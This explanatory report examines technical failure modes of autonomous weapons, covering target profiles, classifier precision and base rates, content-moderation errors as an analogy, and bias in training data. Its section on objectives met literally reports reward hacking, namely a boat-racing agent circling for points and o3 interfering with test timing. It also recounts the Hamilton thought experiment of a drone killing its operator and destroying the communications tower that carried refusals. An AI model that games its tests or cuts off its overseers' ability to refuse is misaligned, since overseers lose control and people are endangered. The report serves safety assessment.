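# Technical failure modes of autonomous weapons systems

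## What an autonomous weapon does, and what its designers do not know about it

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The landmine is an old and simple example. It explodes under whatever is heavy enough to set it off, and the soldier who laid it does not know who or what that will be. Guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, and protection systems that do the same for tanks, can also fire without a person choosing the target. Some newer designs use machine learning to recognize targets in camera images, and the engineers who built the recognition software often cannot say what it responds to, where it will fail or how far to trust the confidence it reports. A safety assessor, who must judge the weapon before an armed force uses it, therefore starts with incomplete answers from the people who know the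 software best.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The definition above comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war. It is close to the definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, which became common in the international debate, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains what "without human intervention" means. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors take readings, which may be of heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The weapon strikes when these readings match a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that it treats as marking a target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC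 wrote in 2021 that the user therefore "does not choose, or even know" the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

This definition does not require artificial intelligence. Autonomy in some other function does not make a weapon autonomous, so the definition excludes a drone that only navigates by itself and a missile that locks on to a target a person has picked. Outlook India describes Ukrainian interceptor drones that complete the chase alone after an operator selects an incoming drone and orders the attack. The operator of a remotely piloted weapon controls the attack throughout, even if software helps to steer or identify objects. It can be hard to tell after an attack whether the weapon was autonomous. For example, when a drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, people reportedly chose the place and onboard software chose the object to hit.

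A decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes targets while a person decides whether to attack, and the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such systems. The boundary is less sharp for the study of technical failure, because the same recognition software can be used in both kinds of system. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cautions that a definition that begins at launch may be too narrow when software has already shaped the choice of targets.

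States have moved towards similar wording. In Geneva, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a common description. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even where a person has set the target's parameters. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he had stated for the record before the adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for. A system is still covered if the attackers name only a class of objects and it picks among them. The description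 remains a working one, and the conference of November 2026 gave experts two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Much of the public debate instead asks whether a human is "in the loop" and approves each attack, "on the loop" and can watch and stop it, or "out of the loop" and can do neither. These are not agreed legal categories, and they are poor technical ones because the answer depends on which loop one means. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot who decides to launch it is in the loop, but no human is in the loop while the missile guides itself to the target. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a system whose operator can choose to run it with a human in, on or out of the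 loop. Even specialists can misstate the rules. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a US colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who wrongly said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle. An assessor does better to ask which step of an attack a person controls, with what information, and until what moment.

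### One engagement, step by step

A munition might circle over a road with a camera and have a type of armoured vehicle as its target profile. Its attack has six steps.

The first step is sensing, in which a lens gathers visible or infrared light and a detector turns it into a grid of numbers. Engineers design this step from physics and write its corrections by hand. Later steps use only those numbers, so the weapon cannot recover detail that fog, dust or glare has removed from the image.

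The next step is detection, in which software separates possible objects from the background. A radar can do this with a hand-written rule that picks out every echo above a certain strength. Camera images usually require a learned model, often the same one that performs the third step, classification. A classifier scores an input against several categories and assigns it to one of them. Older air-defence weapons classify objects by written rules about properties such as speed and heading. Designers generally use a learned model to tell an armoured vehicle from a lorry under a tarpaulin, because nobody can write rules that distinguish the two by their pixels.

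The fourth step is called a decision to attack, though the ICRC points out that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon. The munition typically checks a short list of hand-written conditions: the score exceeds a set value, the object is within the permitted area, and the permitted time has not run out. Control software then guides the munition by converting the object's position into steering commands. Its equations are also hand-written, although the tracker that follows the object between video frames may be learned. At impact, a fuse sets off the warhead, and its effects reach anyone nearby.

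An early error affects every later step. If the classifier mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, the weapon will hit the bus even if its guidance works perfectly. According to the ICRC, performance depends on whether the profile describes a military objective, how accurately the sensor detects what the profile requires, how reliably the software and fuse act on that information, and how accurate the strike is.

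The difference between written and learned steps matters to the assessor because they need different kinds of review. If a written rule is wrong, a reviewer can read it, find the faulty condition and change it, but a learned step has no such condition to find. UNIDIR noted in 2016 that developers of self-driving cars combined machine learning with handcrafted rules and fail-safes, but that the learned parts were still difficult to check.

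### How training produces a classifier

Training starts with thousands of images that a person or another program has labelled by category. The classifier is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and a modern image model has millions of them. At first the weights are random, so the classifier's answers are too.

For each image, the formula produces a score between 0 and 1 for every category. A second formula, the loss, measures how bad the answer was. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score given to the correct category. If an image shows an armoured vehicle and the score for "armoured vehicle" is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a score of 0.5 it is 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. The computer then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase or decrease would lower the average loss,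 and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. Afterwards, the engineers measure performance on test images kept out of training.

A score such as 0.83 does not by itself determine whether the weapon treats an object as a target, so the designers set a threshold, and the software marks every object that scores above it as a target. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold makes the system miss fewer real targets (false negatives) but mark more non-targets as targets (false positives), and raising it does the reverse.

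### What a 95 per cent success rate can conceal

Suppose that 10,000 vehicles use the road while the munition is active and that 100 of them are military. The classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the rest as military.

| | Marked as target | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 95 | 5 (false negatives) | 100 |
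| Other vehicles | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95 per cent. But only 95 of the 590 vehicles it marks are military. Its precision, the share of marked objects that really are targets, is therefore 16 per cent. If the munition attacks one marked vehicle at random, the odds are about five to one that it strikes a non-military vehicle.

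The cause is the base rate, the share of all objects in view that really are targets, which here is 1 per cent. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, the relation is:

precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same classifier's precision rises to 95 per cent over a front-line track where half the vehicles are military. Precision depends on the mix of vehicles as well as the classifier, so a figure from a test range with equal numbers of tanks and lorries is a poor guide to precision on a civilian road. To reach 95 per cent precision on that road while still finding 95 military vehicles, the classifier could make only 5 false positives among 9,900 other vehicles, an error rate of about 0.05 per cent. This is a hundred times lower than the rate assumed.

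A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but also detects fewer military vehicles. If it cut the detection rate to 80 per cent and the false-positive rate to 0.5 per cent, the system would mark about 130 vehicles, of which 80 would be military. Precision would be 62 per cent, and the system would miss 20 military vehicles.

Real errors are also less evenly spread than the table suggests. The 495 may include nearly every farm lorry of one model. The drivers of that model would then face almost all the risk, but the totals would not show it.

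### Four kinds of ignorance

Training lowers the loss by using whatever features separate the categories in the examples. If the colour of the ground separates them as well as the outline of a turret does, the weights may come to respond to the ground instead. The designers see the loss fall in either case. They can print out every weight, but they cannot tell from a list of several million numbers which feature the network uses. UNIDIR remarked in 2016 that people widely assumed that developers can inspect and alter the software, and that this makes a robust safeguard; it doubted how well the safeguard would work in highly autonomous systems. Methods for probing a trained network were crude at that time and have improved since, but the problem remains. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article in Popular Science, describes a sales demonstration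 in October 2020 in which an executive presented a targeting algorithm that he said could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, while his video marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. Viewers could see the mistake, but not which features had led the algorithm to treat the person and the tree alike.

Designers who do not know which features a classifier relies on do not know how it will fail. If they knew it relied on hot engines, they would know to test it on sun-warmed vehicles; without that knowledge, they can only test widely. Engineers use mathematical proof for some safety-critical software, but it offers little help here, because a proof needs an exact statement of correct behaviour and nobody has one for "recognizes armoured vehicles". Nor can tests cover all the variety in the world. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) concludes that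 autonomous systems will suffer failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". "Impossible to anticipate" is a slight overstatement, because engineers can foresee general sources of failure, such as bad weather or unfamiliar vehicles, even where they cannot foresee the particular case. But an unforeseen case can still be deadly. If an infrared sensor's software classified a cluster of radiators as a group of people, and no test had ever included radiators, soldiers would have no reason to suspect an error until the shooting was over.

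The designers are also unsure how far to trust the score. It lies between 0 and 1, but training does not guarantee that it behaves like a probability. In many classifiers the scores for all categories must add up to 1, so a classifier whose only categories are tank, lorry and car divides all of its confidence among those three even when the image shows a combine harvester. Long training can also raise confidence without raising accuracy, because once the classifier labels every training image correctly, pushing the scores for the correct labels closer to 1 still lowers the loss. Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated classifier labels correctly about 900 of every thousand objects that it scores at 0.9. The threshold in the attack rule depends on calibration, which engineers can check on their test images but which may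 not hold over an unfamiliar town.

Finally, a designer may understand a classifier well but not know what will happen when its output goes to a tracker, a datalink, a second weapon and a tired operator. UNIDIR borrows the idea of tight coupling from the study of industrial accidents. In a tightly coupled system, the parts have no slack between them, so a fault in one affects the next before anyone can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators disbelieved correct instrument readings because the readings did not fit their understanding of how the plant could behave. Extra safeguards do not always solve the problem, because each backup adds connections that can behave in unforeseen ways. In war, the weapon also interacts with enemy systems, which designers cannot test against if the enemy keeps them secret. The ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with these systems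 among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in conflict than in peacetime.

The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to blind firing and is therefore unlawful. If this standard requires a full explanation, it would rule out practically every weapon that uses a deep neural network for targeting, since nobody can fully explain such a network's output. The experts' draft of December 2025 contains a narrower requirement, that users be able to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. People can often predict how a device will behave without understanding it, provided that it operates in the conditions in which they tested it. The narrower requirement is therefore more practical, but it depends entirely on a match between test conditions and conditions of use, which war tends to disrupt.

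An assessor can then put the following questions, in this order:

1. Does the target profile describe something that sensors can measure and that is really a lawful target?
2. Who chose and labelled the training data, and which people, vehicles and places do they misrepresent?
3. What has the classifier learned to respond to?
4. Do its performance and its stated confidence hold in conditions it has not met before?
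5. What happens when an enemy sets out to deceive it?
6. If a language model or a vision-language model takes part in targeting, what new errors does it bring?
7. Do the guidance, the remaining software and the connected systems work safely together?
8. Could a human supervisor notice an error and stop the attack in time?
9. What must tests of the whole weapon show before anyone may use it, and where may they use it?

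## Defining the target: what automated content moderation shows

The laws of war define whom and what soldiers may attack in words such as "combatant", "civilian" and "surrender". A soldier applies these words by looking at a scene and working out what is happening. An autonomous weapon has only its sensor readings, so its designers must replace each word with a proxy, a measurable substitute for something nobody can measure directly. A uniform may stand in for membership of an army, or a hot engine for a vehicle in military use. Where the proxy doesn't match the meaning of the word, the weapon attacks the wrong targets even if its sensors and software work exactly as designed.

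Armed forces publish little about how often this happens. Social media companies have faced a similar problem for years in content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules. Their record is far more open because users complain, outside groups investigate and the companies publish counts. Content moderation is the best documented civilian case of turning a rule written for people into categories for a machine.

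### From a rule to a detector

A platform might forbid praise of terrorism. Trained moderators can apply that rule, though they may disagree about hard cases. Software needs the rule in another form. Human Rights Watch's 2020 investigation *Video Unavailable* describes the methods the large platforms adopted.

The simplest method is matching uploads against known files. Once a company has judged a video to be terrorist content, a program computes its hash, a short code that works as a fingerprint. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed in December 2016 to share a database of these codes, which held more than 300,000 by July 2020. Software compares each new upload with the database and can block a match before anyone sees it. According to Human Rights Watch, shortened or slowed-down copies get through. The code also contains no information about who is posting the video or why.

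Detecting new material requires a classifier, which gives each post a score for each kind of violation. A company can set two thresholds for these scores. With hypothetical thresholds of 0.6 and 0.95, software might delete posts that score above the upper one, send those in between to a human moderator, and leave the rest alone. Lowering the upper threshold saves staff time but removes more posts that break no rules without review. The moderators' verdicts serve as new training examples, and users can usually appeal a removal. Twitter told Human Rights Watch in 2020 that it used content classifiers to choose what its staff should review first, and that the technology was not accurate enough to automate the decisions fully.

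How well automated moderation works depends on the rule it enforces. Nudity is mostly visible in the image, but praise depends on who is speaking, to whom and for what purpose, so two identical posts can fall on opposite sides of the rule. This puts a hard limit on accuracy. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who upload a particular execution video want to glorify the killing and 30 per cent want to document it. Software that receives only the video must classify every upload the same way, so it will be wrong in at least 30 per cent of cases. More training data and a larger model would not help. The error falls only if the software also receives information that separates the two groups, such as the caption or account history, and sometimes no such information exists.

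### The same video as propaganda and as evidence

In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a commander in a Libyan armed group, for murder as a war crime. The warrant was based largely on seven videos of killings posted on social media, some by the unit he commanded. The same video can be a boast when the unit posts it and evidence when an investigator does.

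Investigators have lost a good deal of such material. In April 2020, Human Rights Watch rechecked 5,396 posts and videos that its reports had cited since 2007 and found that 619 (11 per cent) were no longer available. By June 2020, the Syrian Archive, which collects recordings of abuses in Syria, had preserved 1,748,358 YouTube videos, of which 361,061 (21 per cent) were no longer online.

Neither figure is a count of classifier errors, because users delete or hide their own videos and the error messages seldom made clear who had removed what. Nick Waters, an investigator at the research group Bellingcat, found an unusually clear video of a 2015 airstrike in Yemen that had been on YouTube for years. It disappeared the day after he and a colleague watched it. An acquaintance asked YouTube about it on Waters's behalf, but said he could not disclose the mechanism.

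Many removals may also have been correct under the platform's rule. Human Rights Watch accepts that companies should promptly take down material that could incite violence, but objects that nobody had arranged to keep copies for investigators. The rule did not account for investigators' needs, and testing whether the software followed the rule would not have revealed that omission.

### Words that change meaning with the speaker

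Moderation is also difficult because the meaning of a phrase varies with dialect and place. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Palestinian users complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. Meta, their owner, commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR, which reported in September 2022. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that it had missed violations in both languages, but more in Hebrew.

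Part of the difference would have existed even if every classifier had been accurate, because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic and none in Hebrew, so its software searched Arabic posts for violations much more actively. BSR also pointed to the company's legal obligations concerning designated terrorist organizations and to the loss of Hebrew-speaking staff shortly before the crisis. It named two further possible causes for Meta to investigate but established neither: the Arabic classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and posts may have gone to reviewers who did not know the dialect. BSR also could not determine the right rate of removal, because nobody knew how many violating posts each country produced.

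One error in the same crisis did not involve machine learning. An employee of a Meta contractor was updating a list of blocked hashtags from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa. Meta's search then hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, because the software correctly matched a hashtag that was a poor proxy for the armed group.

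Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Since November 2024, a system has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and prioritized sending them to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but its update includes no error rates from before and after the change.

Sap, Card, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on English tweets that people had labelled as offensive or harmless. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. Labellers called a tweet offensive less often when they knew the writer's dialect. Outsiders can read a phrase as hostile when its usual speakers find it friendly, and the classifiers had learned to label tweets as outsiders would.

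In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, apparently because of a mistake of this sort. Facebook's automatic translation turned the post into "attack them" in Hebrew, and no Arabic-speaking officer read it before the arrest, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. A police spokeswoman confirmed to The Times of Israel that officers had arrested him on suspicion of incitement and soon released him (*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, 2017). Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) notes that the police confirmed only the mistaken arrest, so the account of the translation rests on Haaretz. If that account is right, officers made the decision to arrest him, but they relied on a text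 whose meaning the software had already changed.

### How many removals are mistakes

When the pandemic sent YouTube's moderators home in the spring of 2020, the company had to choose between removing less content and letting machines remove more without human review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose more automated removal and knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removals rose from 6.1 million videos in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second; the second figure comes from Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

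Appeals give some idea of how many more videos YouTube removed by mistake after the change. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reported that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and that the number of videos YouTube put back rose from 41,000 to 161,000. The share of appealed removals that YouTube reversed therefore rose from about a quarter to about half.

At least 1.4 per cent of the 11.4 million removals were wrong, since 161,000 videos were restored. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the others, the total would be over 5 million. The true number is probably between the two, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, but fewer than 3 per cent of removals led to an appeal and the rest went unexamined. Appeals can miss many mistakes. Of the items Facebook had removed as terrorist propaganda, it restored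 22,900 after users appealed and 199,200 without any appeal in the first quarter of 2020, according to company figures collected by Human Rights Watch, so appeals led to only about a tenth of the corrections.

A better method is to draw a random sample of removals and have people judge them again. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that one or two of every ten removals may have been errors, at a time when Meta was removing millions of items a day. He announced that Meta would raise the threshold, requiring its systems to have much higher confidence before taking content down. Meta later began to publish its precision, the share of removed items that broke a rule. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of June 2026, which means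 roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. That would be an improvement on Kaplan's estimate, though his was loose and the two figures may not cover the same removals.

The company also reports its mistakes in a way that makes them look much rarer. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced in one quarter were wrongly removed. Both figures can be true, because this one is a share of everything posted and the earlier one is a share of everything removed. Even 0.1 per cent of 100 billion posts is 100 million. A weapon's maker could make errors look rare in the same way by dividing mistaken strikes by all the vehicles that drove past, so an assessor should ask what share of strikes were mistaken.

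Another limitation of precision, which matters more for weapons, is that it cannot detect a bad policy. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers label each sampled item as violating or not violating the company's policies, with a third person to settle disagreements. The reviewers use the same policies as the system, so this procedure measures only how faithfully the system applies them. Likewise, a test that compares a weapon's choices with its target profile cannot detect a bad profile.

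### Account bans and language models

Closing an account is a much heavier penalty than removing one post, and in 2025 and 2026 users in several countries complained that Meta was closing accounts by mistake. Many received notices accusing them of child sexual exploitation. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* describes a young woman who lost an account devoted to her dogs. Meta restored it and told the family "We got this wrong", but only after a television station had asked about the case. Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’* describes a restaurant owner who suspects that she was flagged for a video of her staff with the caption "love these kids". If she is right, the system reacted to words and images that do occur in exploitation cases and missed the context that made them innocent. Another user in the same report, a great-grandmother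 banned on the same charge, said that Meta never told her which post or photo had led to the ban. A petition about such bans had nearly 56,000 signatures by 30 January 2026.

The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, took its first case on a closed account in 2026. Its decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), upheld the ban because the user had threatened a journalist with severe violence, but criticized how Meta disables accounts. The Board drew on more than 750 public comments, according to SMEX, a digital rights organization. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reported that many came from people who said no human appeared to be involved in decisions on their accounts, including on appeal. Review by a second AI system adds little if it has the same blind spots as the first, but Constantin (2026),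 in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, found that this is often a user's only route of appeal.

None of this yields a rate of wrongful bans. Complaints and petitions show that the problem exists, but they attract the people with the strongest grievances, and Meta's precision figure counts pieces of content, not bans. Meta also disclosed that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. All users of a platform depend on the same software, so one fault can harm many of them at once. Munitions running identical software would also share its faults.

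Meta now also uses large language models for moderation, which can process a post together with its caption and replies and so should handle context better than a keyword filter. The evidence so far is thin. Meta credits them with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 per cent of content views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. However, nudity is among the easier categories, and Meta had said in March that it would start to use AI tools to measure how common violations are. If the model that removes posts and the model that measures what is left fail to detect the same violations, those violations will be missing from the statistics too. A language model also cannot use context it is not given, and a munition's camera supplies an image from above, with no caption and no history of the people in it.

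### Combatants, civilians, the wounded and the surrendering

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the central definitions. They differ greatly in how much of what they describe a sensor could detect.

| Category | What the law asks | What a sensor might register | What the reading leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Does the person belong to the armed forces of a party? | Uniform, openly carried weapon | Whether the person is a medic, or has stopped fighting |
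| Civilian | Is the person outside the armed forces? | No mark of its own | Almost everything |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Is this act part of the fighting, and is it still going on? | A weapon, digging beside a road | What the act is for |
| Wounded | Is the person unable to fight, and refraining from any hostile act? | A body lying still | Whether the person is hurt, asleep or taking aim |
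| Surrendering | Has the person clearly shown an intention to surrender? | Raised hands, a white flag | Any sign that the designers did not foresee |
| Military radar | Does it contribute to military action, and would destroying it bring a definite advantage? | Frequency and pattern of its pulses | Who is using it, and who is standing beside it |

Combatants have a duty to distinguish themselves from civilians, which is partly why they wear uniforms, but many fighters in civil wars wear none. Civilians have no distinguishing mark because the law defines them as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces. A designer can add a "civilian" category to a classifier, but the classifier will learn what the civilians in its training images looked like. The treaty also requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A classifier cannot make that judgment, so whoever sets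 its threshold decides how much uncertainty is acceptable before the weapon fires.

The profile for "a fighter" might then be a person who carries a long, rifle-shaped object and moves with others who do the same. This describes many soldiers, but also police officers, hunters and, in some regions, herders guarding their animals. The software may correctly detect their rifles every time and count them as true positives because they fit the profile, even though they are civilians under the law. Better cameras would only increase the number of civilians identified as fighters.

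A fighter's status can also change faster than his appearance. A soldier who is badly wounded becomes protected, yet he still matches the target profile because he wears his uniform, has his rifle beside him and still gives off body heat. He has also stopped moving, which makes him easier to track. Surrender involves a deliberate signal, but the law requires only that the intention be clear and prescribes no single gesture. A weapon that recognizes only raised hands will miss the surrender of someone who waves a shirt from a window.

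A radar emitting on a given band is much better suited to profiling. A receiver can measure the frequency, length and rhythm of its pulses, and some combinations belong to known types of air-defence radar. The radar emits this signal by doing what makes it a military threat, so the signal is a close proxy for the target category. The signal stops when the operators switch the radar off.

Even a target profile based on radar emissions leaves some gaps. A civilian weather or air traffic radar may transmit on a band close to the military one. An army may have parked its radar beside a clinic, or the radar's crew may be surrendering. The profile describes the radar but not its surroundings, although the law also requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Somebody must make that judgement before launch and limit the area and time of the attack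 so that the judgement stays valid.

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit the use of autonomous weapons against people and limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Experience with content moderation provides technical support for this distinction. An air-defence radar is military by nature, whereas a house becomes a military objective only when fighters use it, and it looks the same on camera before, during and after that use. A target profile for such houses would lack necessary context, as moderation software does when it must judge an execution video without knowing who posted it.

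### Objectives met literally

Designers must also turn the purpose of an attack into instructions, and software follows those instructions even if they don't capture the purpose. Suppose a munition is programmed to hit the best match for an armoured vehicle before its fuel runs out. If the area contains no armoured vehicles, the best match may be a tractor. A minimum match score would guard against this, provided the score is reliable. Or suppose the target profile describes a type of tank but not whether it still works. A burning wreck keeps the tank's outline, so a second munition may strike it while the crew are climbing out.

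Such gaps are harder to foresee when a system learns its behaviour from a reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and comes to favour those that earn the most points, so it can exploit any difference between what earns points and what its designers intended. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described a program trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared, because this scored more than finishing the race. Newer systems still do this. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model, when told to make a program run faster, sometimes interfered with the timing of the test.

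The best-known military example is a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles, while a human operator approved or refused each attack. The drone lost points when the operator refused, so it killed the operator. After further training taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

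The Society published a summary of the talk, and newspapers around the world reported the story as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one. Hamilton then told the Society that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested it. People still repeat the first version as fact.

The story is therefore no evidence of how any drone behaves. Its reasoning holds up if the scoring rewards destroyed missiles and gives nothing for obeying a refusal, the simulation allows the drone to attack its own side, and training runs long enough for the program to discover that doing so earns more points. The story does not describe the simple munitions that circle over a road, because they do not learn from rewards while they fly. An assessor who meets a system that did learn from rewards should ask what earned points, what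 the simulation allowed, and whether the designers corrected the objective or, as in Hamilton's story, only forbade the last bad result.

### What nobody can restore

Error rates in content moderation are a poor guide to the error rate of a weapon. Slang and irony are harder to classify than the outline of a tank, but a platform has billions of labelled examples, while an armed force may have a few thousand. Enemy soldiers also try to hide from the software or imitate a lawful target, which most platform users do not. Meta's 91 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that a weapon would be either more or less accurate.

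The consequences of a mistake differ even more. YouTube could choose to remove too much in 2020 because it could put videos back, and it restored 161,000 in three months. When software alone had removed a video, the company did not give the user a strike, a warning that can lead to the loss of a channel, unless it had very high confidence in the violation. YouTube let software act alone where it could undo the result and was more cautious where the harm would last, as the harm from a weapon always does.

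Correction also depends on somebody discovering the mistake. A user can notice that a post has been removed and complain, but after a strike the people who could have explained the error may be dead, and the attacker often holds the only recording. In one strike on a target chosen by people, the coalition fighting the Islamic State bombed two compounds near Mosul on 20 September 2015 and posted a video that called them a car-bomb factory. Bassim Razzo recognized his own home and his brother's in the video. The attack had killed four members of his family. The coalition took the video down in November 2016 after the journalist Azmat Khan asked about it, but she and her colleagues had kept a copy. Based on the evidence they gathered, the coalition eventually offered Razzo compensation. He refused it because it covered only a fraction of his medical costs and property damage.

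## Choosing and labelling the data: how classifiers become biased

Once designers have settled on a target profile, they train a classifier to recognise it from labelled examples. People choose those examples and decide what each one shows, and training builds mistakes made at either step into the classifier's weights. A classifier is biased when its errors fall more heavily on some people, vehicles or places than on others.

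Classifiers usually become biased because the sample leaves out a group, the labels are wrong, the designers train on a poor proxy, or the system's own decisions shape the data it later learns from. The best evidence for all four causes comes from civilian systems, which researchers have been able to buy or examine.

### Groups missing from the sample

Training lowers a classifier's average loss across all the images, and a group that appears in only one image in a hundred has little influence on that average. The classifier can therefore do badly on that group and still perform well overall.

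*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph of the face. In two collections of faces that researchers used to test such programs, 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4 and 7.4 per cent were women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of it, and a dermatologist decided each person's final skin-type label. On these portraits, the programs' error rates were as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The portraits had even lighting and nearly fixed poses, so awkward angles do not explain the gap.

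The make-up of the test collection determines whether anyone notices the bias. A program that failed on 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent of everyone else would be 97.7 per cent accurate on the first of the older collections, where those women were rarest, and 92 per cent accurate on the new one.

Because the companies had not published their training data, the study could show that the programs failed one group more often, but not that missing photographs were the reason. Cameras may also contribute, since their default settings expose lighter skin better. The companies later released new versions, which had much lower error rates for darker-skinned women in a repeat test published in 2019.

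The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found stronger evidence about the cause when it tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). When the algorithms had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces. This would make sense if the developers had trained them on more Asian faces, though NIST did not test this explanation.

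A gap of that size matters most when software searches a list. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000 for one group and one in 1,000 for another. If it compares an innocent person's face with a watch list of 1,000 people from the same group, it will produce a false match in about one search in a hundred for the first group and one false match per search, on average, for the second.

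NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares face recognition algorithms by how much their false positives and false negatives vary with age, sex and race, in a table last updated in March 2025. It cautions that false negatives depend strongly on image quality, so a high rate for one group may reflect poor photography. Buyers of face recognition software can consult this table before choosing a product, but no public equivalent exists for software that recognizes military vehicles. For that software, the group missing from the data might be a regional make of lorry or any vehicle under snow.

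### Labels that carry the labeller's error

Training treats every label as correct. If a labeller mistakes water tankers for military fuel tankers, the classifier learns to do the same, and a test that uses the same labels counts the classifier's mistake as correct. The hate-speech classifiers that marked African American English as offensive learned this error from their labellers.

The problem is worse when targets are rare. On the earlier road, 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are military. If a labeller recognizes all 100 but mistakes 1 per cent of the other 9,900 for military vehicles, the "military" category will hold 199 examples. Of these, 99, or nearly half, will be wrong, even though the labeller was right about 99 per cent of the vehicles. The mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Labellers tend to mislabel the vehicles that most resemble military ones, which are the vehicles a classifier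 most needs to distinguish from them.

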